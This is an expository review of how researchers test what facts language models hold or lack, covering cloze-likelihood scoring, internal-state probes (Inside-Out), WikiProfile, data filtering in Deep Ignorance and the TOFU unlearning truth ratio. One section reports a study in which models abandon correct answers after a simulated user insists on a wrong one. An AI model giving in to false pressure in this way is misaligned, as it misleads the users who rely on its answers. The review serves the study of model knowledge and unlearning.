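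A list of the top five tokens isn't enough for a cloze-likelihood test. If Canberra is on the list and Sydney isn't, the tester knows which is more probable but not by how much. If both are missing, the tester can't tell which is more probable. For an answer with several tokens, the service must also give the probability of each later token given the answer's earlier tokens.

Sampling many answers can replace some of the missing information. An answer with probability p turns up at least once in n samples with probability

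1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 47% chance of appearing at least once in 64 samples and a 92% chance in 256. An answer with a probability of 0.00003, roughly what Berglund and colleagues measured for the correct names in reversed questions, has less than a 1% chance of appearing even in 256 samples. Sampling can therefore show which answers a model tends to give, but not whether one very improbable answer is slightly more likely than another.

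A short list of top tokens works for lettered questions, because the letters are usually among the most probable replies. Researchers tested GPT-3 on MMLU this way, using its top five tokens. But the prompt then has to include the options, and in Bondielli and colleagues' control, scores obtained with the options in the prompt behaved like prompted answers.

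## Inside-Out and WikiProfile: facts a model holds but does not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models hold more facts than they express. For 9% of its questions, a model never gave the correct answer in a thousand attempts, even though a simple program that reads the model's internal states ranked that answer above all the others. Testing for such unexpressed facts requires a definition of knowledge that applies to both probabilities and internal states.

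### Knowledge as a share of pairs

For a fact triple (s, r, o), let A be the set of correct answers to a question q, in all their surface forms, and W the set of plausible wrong answers of the same type. A scoring method S gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact is the share of pairs in which the correct answer a gets a higher number than the wrong answer w:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, w)) / (number of correct answers × number of wrong answers)

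If the question has several phrasings, K is the average over them. Full knowledge, written K*, is 1 if every pair is ranked correctly for every phrasing, and 0 otherwise.

With one correct answer, one wrong answer and probability as the scoring method, K is the result of an ordinary cloze-likelihood test. With one correct answer and many wrong ones, K and K* work like the average and strict scores of Ammar Khodja and colleagues. A model's K can differ between scoring methods, and Gekhman and colleagues compare four. They use questions, but note that the definition could also compare statements that follow a fixed template.

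Two of the methods use the probability that the model will write the answer, either directly as P(a | q) or normalised for length as P(a | q)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens in the answer.

The third method, P(True), comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The tester shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and records the probability of "A". This way, different wordings of the same answer don't compete for probability. In the original study, a 52-billion-parameter model usually gave its correct answers a higher P(True) than its wrong ones, but without solved examples in the prompt, the values were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Poor calibration matters little for K, which depends only on the order of the answers' scores.

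The fourth method is a linear classifier that takes the model's internal state after the model has read the question and an answer, and outputs a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues call the other three methods external because those methods use only the model's output probabilities. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the classifier's average K is significantly higher than that of the best external method.

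### The Volvo B58

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It's a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
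| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. Length normalisation gets one fewer pair right, because it moves the longer "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and ties it with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking.

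The classifier ranks every pair correctly, but it gives even "Volvo Buses" a score below 0.5. With 0.5 as the cutoff, it would reject all six answers. K is a relative measure, so a perfect K doesn't mean that the classifier would accept the right answer if that were the only one it scored.

A tester who compared only the probabilities of "Volvo" and "BMW" would get a relative score of ln (0.012 / 0.761), or −4.15, and the model would clearly fail. It would pass if the alternative were "Stellantis".

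### How much the models held back

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions, each about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. They avoided questions about capitals, because a model can guess from a list of about 200, and about birthplaces, because a city and a country may both be right.

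For each question, Inside-Out sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the one it gives when it always picks the most probable token. It also added the database's answer when that was missing, as it was for 64% of the questions. Another language model judged which answers were correct. Exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the relation.

On average, the classifier's K was 40% higher than the best external method's. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a 40% gap could mean a K of 0.70 instead of 0.50. The classifier had a higher K for all three models on all four relations. P(True) was always the best external method, so the models were better at judging an answer than at producing it.

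The wrong answers are sampled from the model itself, so they tend to be ones to which it assigns a high probability. This puts the two probability-based methods at a disadvantage. But it gives the classifier no obvious advantage over P(True), and the 40% figure comes from comparing those two.

In the most surprising cases, the model never wrote a correct answer. An answer with a probability of 0.003 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so most of these answers must be less probable than that. In 7.2% of the questions, the model never wrote a correct answer and the database's answer had a probability below 0.01, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong one. Few of these cases can be due to luck. For the spouse questions, the models produced roughly 220 different wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

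The classifier was less impressive at choosing a final answer:

| How the researchers chose the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 21.2% |
| Most probable of the sampled answers | 22.3% |
| Sampled answer with the highest classifier score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the database's answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Any correct answer among the samples | 44.3% |

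The classifier did only 1.4 percentage points better than plain probability. On about a fifth of the questions, the model had written a correct answer but the classifier did not rank it first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were lucky guesses.

### Does the classifier find the fact or learn the task?

A trained classifier could learn to do the task itself instead of reading out what the model has stored. To reduce this risk, Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions that don't appear in the test. For marriages, they also removed questions so that nobody asked about in training was an answer in the test, or vice versa. This kept the classifier from learning a test marriage through a training question about the other spouse.

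Inside-Out trained its classifier only on questions that the model had answered correctly, each with one right and one wrong answer. Otherwise, most wrong answers would have come from questions the model couldn't answer, and the classifier might have learned to recognise difficult questions. The wrong answers came from the model because invented ones would often be improbable, and the classifier might have learned to detect improbable answers instead of wrong ones.

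These precautions make it very unlikely that the classifier learned who makes the Volvo B58, but they don't rule out that it learned general cues. Both correct answers in the example share the word "Volvo" with the question, so a rule that prefers such answers would also rank all eight pairs correctly. The training data may contain another cue, because the right answers matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual and garbled text more likely. A classifier that learned to prefer tidy names would favour the database's answer when the researchers added it to the list.

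In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found such cues in a different task. They had models write conclusions to logical arguments and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, worked about as well as a classifier on internal states, and sometimes clearly better. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Names of companies and spouses offer fewer cues, so the problem is probably smaller in *Inside-Out*.

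There is another objection, based on their main experiment. A model with 0.6 billion parameters was asked whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and it answered "YES" all 1,200 times. A classifier on its internal states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, but the model's log-probability for "YES" minus its log-probability for "NO" reached 0.89. This difference was above zero for every conclusion but tended to be larger for the valid ones, so raising the threshold from zero to a fitted value increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the log-probability difference.

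Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. This conclusion only partly applies to *Inside-Out*, because K has no threshold. P(True) also compares the probabilities of two tokens, but it ranked answers less accurately than the classifier. In addition, Villuri and colleagues used artificial logic problems in their experiment rather than stored facts.

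Even if a classifier reads out the fact correctly, the model may not be able to use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that such classifiers measure whether information is available in the model's internal states, not whether it affects what the model does.

### WikiProfile: encoding and recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) look for unexpressed facts by grading only what models write. They don't need access to internal states, so they can include commercial models. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguishes encoding a fact (storing it) from recalling it.

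The test for encoding gives the model the Wikipedia text that precedes the answer, typically about 100 words. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the text names three founding members and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A second version ends with a question about the bassist instead. The model answers each version eight times, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers to either version are correct.

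To test recall, they ask four short questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist, in different words, and two ask in reverse for the band he helped to found. The model has to get more than half of its answers right on all four. It takes the recall test once with "thinking", meaning that it writes out intermediate text before it answers, and once without. The encoding test always runs without thinking. The results sort facts into five profiles:

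| Profile | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Calderon and colleagues collected more than 4 million answers from 13 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25% to 33%, and even with thinking they failed to recall 11% to 12%. Smaller models encoded fewer of the facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures became more common.

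The scoring rules make the gap between encoding and recall look larger than it is. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any single task about a fact, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 99% of the time, but all four recall questions only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even though every task is equally hard. Real results for the same fact are correlated, so the effect is smaller in practice. A fairer measure of recall uses only the two questions in the original direction. GPT-5 still passed both for only 82.9% of the facts it had encoded.

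The passage may also help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to filter out facts with trivial or guessable answers, and the smallest Gemma failed on most facts even with the passage. But a large model can guess better from the passage, so some of the 95% to 98% may be inferred rather than stored.

Recall failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group and 63.3% of those in the obscure group.

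### Recognising a reversed fact

Most models also did worse on the reversed questions. GPT-5's recall of encoded facts fell from 82.9% to 74%. When the same questions included four answer options, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed version.

Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only to recall it, but the results don't quite establish this. When "Love and Money" appears as an option, the model can check whether the link it learned from Wikipedia, from the band to its bassist, leads to Paterson, so it doesn't need a stored link from Paterson to the band. The same is true of a likelihood test that gives the name and scores the description.

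### What thinking adds

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. The difference might be smaller if thinking mainly let models work out answers from other facts, although a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related ones it would need.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested why reasoning helps with facts that need no intermediate steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra computation therefore helps even when the text is meaningless, though less than real reasoning does. They then extracted the related facts that the model had mentioned while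 thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest with thinking turned off. This restored most of the benefit. Reasoning can also hurt accuracy, because wrong answers were more likely when the model had made up facts while reasoning.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't reason as well as they could about factual questions by default, and that further training can improve their reasoning.

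A cloze prompt such as "The capital of Australia is" gives the model no passage and no chance to think, so it is closer to WikiProfile's recall questions than to its encoding tasks. Calderon and colleagues found that, out of every 100 facts, the strongest models haven't encoded roughly 4 and have encoded roughly another 30 that they can't recall directly. A tester who treated every recall failure as a missing fact would therefore be wrong in about 30 of 34 cases. A relative score should detect some of those 30 facts, because the true completion only has to score higher than an alternative. WikiProfile grades written answers, so we can't tell from its results how many.

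A tester could make the likelihood test more sensitive by using the Wikipedia passage as the prompt and comparing completions at the end of it. The cost is that a longer passage gives the model more to guess from. Thinking is harder to add, because the probability of a completion then depends on what the model has just written. The tester would have to sample many thinking texts t and average over them:

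P(completion | prompt) ≈ average of P(completion | prompt, t)

If a text already names Canberra, the completion's probability after it will mostly reflect that.

### The last words before the gap

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons between questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording and more conversational ones. But they compared overall results, so phrasing could still have changed whether a model passed or failed on individual facts.

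*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found that phrasing had a large effect when Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, was taught invented capitals. The study trained two copies of the model in two stages. In the first stage, one copy saw 1,000 capitals only as statements, while the other saw them in five forms, including questions and instructions. In the second stage, both copies learned 1,000 new capitals from the same statements, of the form "The capital of X is Y."

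| Prompt for a new capital | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Replacing "is" with a colon made the first copy fail on nearly every fact it had just learned. The gap between the statement and the list form was still almost as large as it could be when the researchers ranked the true capital by probability against all 2,000 candidates. A test with a single alternative would be easier to pass, but it could fail for the same reason.

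The model still held the facts. Jang and colleagues took the internal state from just before the answer in a prompt that worked and inserted it into the list prompt, which raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The first stage also helped when every country in it was paired with the wrong capital, so the copy must have learned something about the prompt's form that didn't depend on true facts.

The last few words before the gap mattered most. In 16 other prompts, accuracy was 2% when only the final word matched the training sentence and 97% when the final four did. These small models were trained on each new fact in one kind of sentence. Large models are trained on well-known facts in many forms, which probably explains why rephrasing had so little effect in WikiProfile. For a rare fact, a cloze prompt is safest if it ends the way ordinary text about that fact would.

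### A wrong answer earlier in the conversation

Jang and colleagues found that adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt did not change which forms worked. But according to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), both the phrasing of a question and unrelated prose can change how much a model relies on memorised facts when the prompt contradicts them.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested what happens after a model has accepted a false correction. They used only questions that the model had first answered correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then insisted on a particular wrong answer until the model agreed. The researchers asked the question again with different parts of the conversation left in place. These are the results for 46 such cases with Llama 3.2 3B:

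| What came before the final question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 16 of 46 |
| The original question and the model's correct answer | 32 of 46 |
| The original question and a neutral reply | 42 of 46 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 |

The difference between the full conversation and the neutral reply is far too large to be due to chance. The same comparison wasn't significant for the Qwen and DeepSeek models after a correction for multiple tests, so the effect may not be general. Part of the effect may be due to repetition, as in Kassner and Schütze's experiment with misleading words, because the full conversation contains the wrong answer several times.

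The wording of the pressure also mattered. Dutta and colleagues compared a standard one-sentence contradiction with 12 alternatives by two writers. On average, the models accepted the wrong answer less often with the alternatives, by 13 to 29 percentage points depending on the model.

The study measures the models' answers, not how they store facts. But a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so whatever Llama had stored about these facts was still there in all 46 cases, including the 30 in which it didn't give the right answer.

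## Deep Ignorance and TOFU: testing that a model does not know something

Some developers need to show that a model lacks a fact, either because they kept it out of the training text or because they tried to remove it later. This is harder than showing that a model has a fact. One good prompt can be enough to show that a model has a fact, if the model prefers the true answer and no cue can explain the preference. A failure shows only that the prompt didn't bring out the answer. The model may never have learned the fact, but the prompt may also have the wrong form, as the list prompts did for Pythia-410M. Further training may also have blocked the answer while leaving the fact in the weights, or damaged the model so badly that it fails on everything.

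The target score is also unclear. On four-option questions without cues to the answer, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. A model that scores only 5% probably knows the facts, because avoiding the right answer that consistently usually requires knowing it. If the questions do contain cues, an ignorant model scores above 25%, and the tester can't tell how far above by reading the questions. The best remedy is to train another model without the facts and measure its score.

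### Models trained on filtered text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on all of the text and the others on text filtered to remove documents about dual-use biology, which is research with both peaceful and harmful applications. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier restored some documents.

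To check what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 four-option questions that serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Many of the answers can be guessed from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, and three larger models given only the options got between 50% and 55%. All three were right on the same 405 questions, while random guessing would produce about 20 such cases. O'Brien and colleagues set these "shortcut" questions aside and called the remaining 868 "robust".

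The researchers also built a cloze version. The prompt contains the question without the options. In each of four runs, the program adds a different answer and computes its length-normalised log-probability. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The researchers removed 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those that include "All of the above", leaving 1,076.

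| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | about chance |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | about chance |

The filtered models appear to retain a good deal of biology knowledge when tested on the original questions. They score nine or ten points above chance even on the robust questions. That margin disappears on the cloze version, so much of it probably came from comparing the answer options.

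The robust questions aren't free of cues either. O'Brien and colleagues removed a question only if all three models answered it correctly from the options alone. Based on a calculation from their figures, Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three, would still get about 34% of the robust questions right this way, roughly what the filtered models get when given the question.

Calling the other 405 questions "shortcuts" is a bit misleading. The strong filter lowered the score on them by 24 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust questions. If the only shortcut were the length of the options, removing biology papers from the training text should have made little difference. The unfiltered model may pick some of the right options because they are true statements about biology, or these questions may simply cover better-known facts. Either way, dropping the 405 questions discards some that measured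 knowledge the filter had removed.

### Why chance on the cloze version means something here

A low score on the cloze version would be weak evidence of ignorance by itself, because the format lowers every model's score and some models evidently know answers that it doesn't elicit. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 64.6% on the robust questions but only 46.3% on the cloze version. Gemma 3 4B scores nine points higher than the unfiltered model on the robust questions, but both score about 36% on the cloze version.

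The comparison with the unfiltered model makes the result more convincing. That model has the same architecture and trained on the same number of tokens, and it scores 11 points above chance on the same test. So the test can detect at least some of what the filter removed. Its range is narrow, however. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

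An accuracy of 36.3% then corresponds to a k of only 0.15. With 1,076 questions, sampling error is about ±2.6 percentage points, so a model that scores exactly 25% could still know around 3% of the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked other explanations for the filtered models' failures. One was that the filter had removed multiple-choice questions along with the biology, leaving the models unused to the format. To test this, they trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 100,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them stayed the same. They didn't report this check for the cloze version.

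Filtering is also unlikely to have damaged the model's general abilities. Before this extra training, the filtered model scored 44.7% on MMLU and the unfiltered one 45.7%, and the two were practically equal on everyday reasoning. The filtered models also answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could understand such questions and use the information but lacked the information itself.

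The training text is still the best evidence that a model does not know something. The word list caught 98% of the relevant papers in a labelled test set, so the researchers had good reason to expect ignorance before they ran the test. The same chance-level score would be much less convincing for a model whose training text is unknown.

### How much the options give away

Stronger models can answer more questions correctly from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku's accuracy from the options alone was 0.204, which is below chance because the selection kept questions on which Haiku tends to prefer a wrong option. On the same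 questions, also from the options alone, GPT-5.6 scored 0.515 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.493.

Length and position explain little of this, since choosing the longest option gets only 0.278 on the full set and always choosing the first gets 0.289. Ovcharov concludes that the strong models recognise which option sounds like real law. For example, in a question about what a child under 14 may do independently, two of the options are "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions", and only the first uses the wording of the Civil Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro and another strong model, GPT-5.4, reproduced a hidden wrong option almost word for word in 8.6% and 6.4% of cases, so they may have seen parts of the exam in training. But they did no better from the options alone on those questions than on the others, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain their scores. Most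 of the other models he tested did little better than their tendency to favour certain letters would predict.

This sort of cue is still somewhat informative in a test of absence. A model has to know some Ukrainian law to recognise the phrase, so answering correctly from the options alone is evidence of knowledge, though not of the particular fact in the question. Ovcharov's result is also less worrying for *Deep Ignorance* than it first appears, because *Deep Ignorance* used much larger models to select the questions than the models it tested.

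Other cues require no knowledge. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and its current version pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging words and the number of negations. The classifier was not given the questions, but it classified 68.9% of the answers correctly. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. Negation helps because the true reply to a misconception is often "No".

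The problem is far worse in HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers. Its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, and the same six features separate them almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973). Namjoo and colleagues also released a reduced TruthfulQA with 476 pairs, on which the features barely separate true answers from false ones (AUROC 0.528). This reduced set is clean only with respect to those six features, much as Ovcharov's questions were clean only for Haiku.

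### What scoring each answer separately removes

When each answer is scored separately, the model can't pick the odd one out, rule out options that mean the same thing, or favour the letter A. But the highest-scoring answer still counts as the model's choice, so anything that makes an answer more probable regardless of the question can affect the result.

| Cue | Options shown together | Answers scored separately |
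|---|---|---|
| Habit of choosing a certain letter or position | Can matter | Removed |
| Odd one out, or options that refer to each other | Can matter | Removed |
| Length and detail | Can matter | Can matter, in a direction that depends on normalisation |
| Fluent or familiar wording | Can matter | Can matter |
| An option that is true whatever the question | Can matter | Can matter |

A model that sees all the options together can learn that test writers tend to make the right one the longest and most detailed. When each option is scored separately, a long answer has an advantage only if its tokens are easy to predict on average. The cloze version of WMDP-Bio includes most of the questions whose right answer is the longest, and the filtered models still scored at chance, so length can't have helped them much. A stronger or more fluent model might benefit more from it.

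A tester can estimate how much these cues contribute by scoring the answers again without the question. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) did this for HellaSwag, once with no question and once with "Lorem ipsum" in its place. If a model still prefers the right answers, that preference doesn't depend on the question.

### The truth ratio

Filtering works only for a developer who can afford to train the model again. "Unlearning" methods try to remove information from a model that has already learned it, for example when someone asks a company to delete their data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU*, a benchmark for such methods. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned two models, Llama 2 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 200 authors and tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors don't exist,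 the researchers could also fine-tune a comparison model on only the remaining authors and be sure it had never seen the others.

Their main measure is the truth ratio, which compares five false answers with a paraphrase of the true one:

truth ratio = average of P(false answer | question)^(1/n) / P(paraphrased true answer | question)^(1/m)

The token counts of the answers are n and m, so the formula uses probabilities per token. One question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased true answer is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and a false one ends in "Romance" instead. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact training sentence, which would make the true answer look better known than it is.

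A ratio below 1 means that the model prefers the true answer. With a single false answer of the same length, the logarithm of the truth ratio is the relative score divided by the number of tokens, with the sign reversed. These numbers are invented:

| Model | True answer, per token | False answers, per token | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the author | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Never saw the author | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
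| After unlearning, version A | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| After unlearning, version B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |

As with perplexity, these per-token figures understate the gap between whole answers. If every answer has 12 tokens, a ratio of 0.67 means the whole true answer is about 130 times as probable as a false one.

Version A gives all the answers much lower probabilities than the model that was never trained on the author, but its ratio is the same. Maini and colleagues chose a relative measure for this reason. Two models trained from different random starting points on the same data, without the author, can give the same answer different probabilities. The ratio also detects a model that no longer writes the true answer but still gives it a higher probability than false ones.

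Version B has gone too far because it gives the true answer a lower probability than the false ones, and nothing would lead a model without the information to do that. The goal is to match the ratio of the model that was never trained on the author. That ratio needn't be 1, because such a model can still guess from the name or the question's wording, just as a model can guess that Matteo Corradi was born in Rome.

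### Comparing with a model that never saw the data

Maini and colleagues compute the truth ratio for every question about the forgotten authors, in both the unlearned model and the comparison model. They compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and call its p-value "forget quality". A high value means the test doesn't detect a difference between the models. When they compared a model trained on all the authors with one trained without 20 of them, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test easily detects ordinary knowledge.

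None of the four unlearning methods tested in TOFU worked well. When the models had to forget two authors, no method produced a p-value above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. With more authors, some models did reach high p-values, but they were no longer useful for anything else. For example, when asked about an author's next steps, one model wrote of a successful series "behind running running running".

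Like the null result in the reversal curse experiment, a high p-value can also come from too little data. With two authors and only 40 questions, the two cumulative distributions can differ by up to 30 percentage points at their widest before the test becomes significant at the 0.05 level. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points.

### What later tests of the measure found

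Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, showed that an improvement in forget quality can be misleading. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so the best possible score is zero. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B to forget two authors, its score rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave the original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer.

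The paraphrases had become about as improbable as in a model that had never seen the authors, but the original sentences had not. With the original answers in the formula, the score was −31.05, so the paraphrasing that was meant to make the test fairer had hidden knowledge the model still had. The score of −5.03 with paraphrases is still a clear failure by TOFU's own standard, since it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001. The improvement does not show that the model had forgotten most of the information.

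Cho and colleagues propose a test without fixed answers. They sample 100 answers per question from both the unlearned model and the comparison model, and measure how much less probable each model's answers are under the other. By this measure, many unlearned models were further from the comparison model than they had been before unlearning.

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 measures on versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained 30 models with the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 without, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. They rearranged the truth ratio so that a higher value means more knowledge:

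modified truth ratio = P(true) / [P(true) + P(false)]

where "true" is again a paraphrase. This had the best AUROC of all 12 measures, 0.95. The probability of the paraphrased answer alone reached only 0.71, so most of the improvement came from the comparison with a false answer. This is some of the most direct evidence that a relative score detects knowledge better than an absolute one.

But the 60 models had either learned the facts in the ordinary way or never seen them. A measure can separate those two groups well and still miss facts that a model has stored but no longer produces. Dorna and colleagues therefore also took models that had passed as unlearned and briefly retrained them on the forgotten facts. If the facts were gone, these models should relearn them no faster than a model that had never seen them. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 on this test, where 1 is ideal, so the unlearned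 models' truth ratios typically recovered more than twice as much as the comparison model's. Some trace of the facts had probably survived in many models that had passed as unlearned on the truth ratio.

How a measure performs also depends on the model and the data. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the comparison with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which takes images as well as text. The truth ratio again came third overall, but its strengths were reversed. It had the best robustness score of the 13 measures, while its AUROC for separating models with and without the knowledge was only 0.814, lower than that of plain probability.

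Damage to the rest of the model can also look like forgetting. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) built harmless questions from keywords in the material that models were supposed to forget. In the worst case, an unlearned model gave incomplete or nonsensical answers to 75.2% of these questions, although the original model could answer them. The figure was 98.7% for questions that a second model had found by searching for failures. Standard benchmarks had shown little loss, so a tester who had checked only those benchmarks and saw such a model fail on a removed fact could easily mistake the damage for successful removal.
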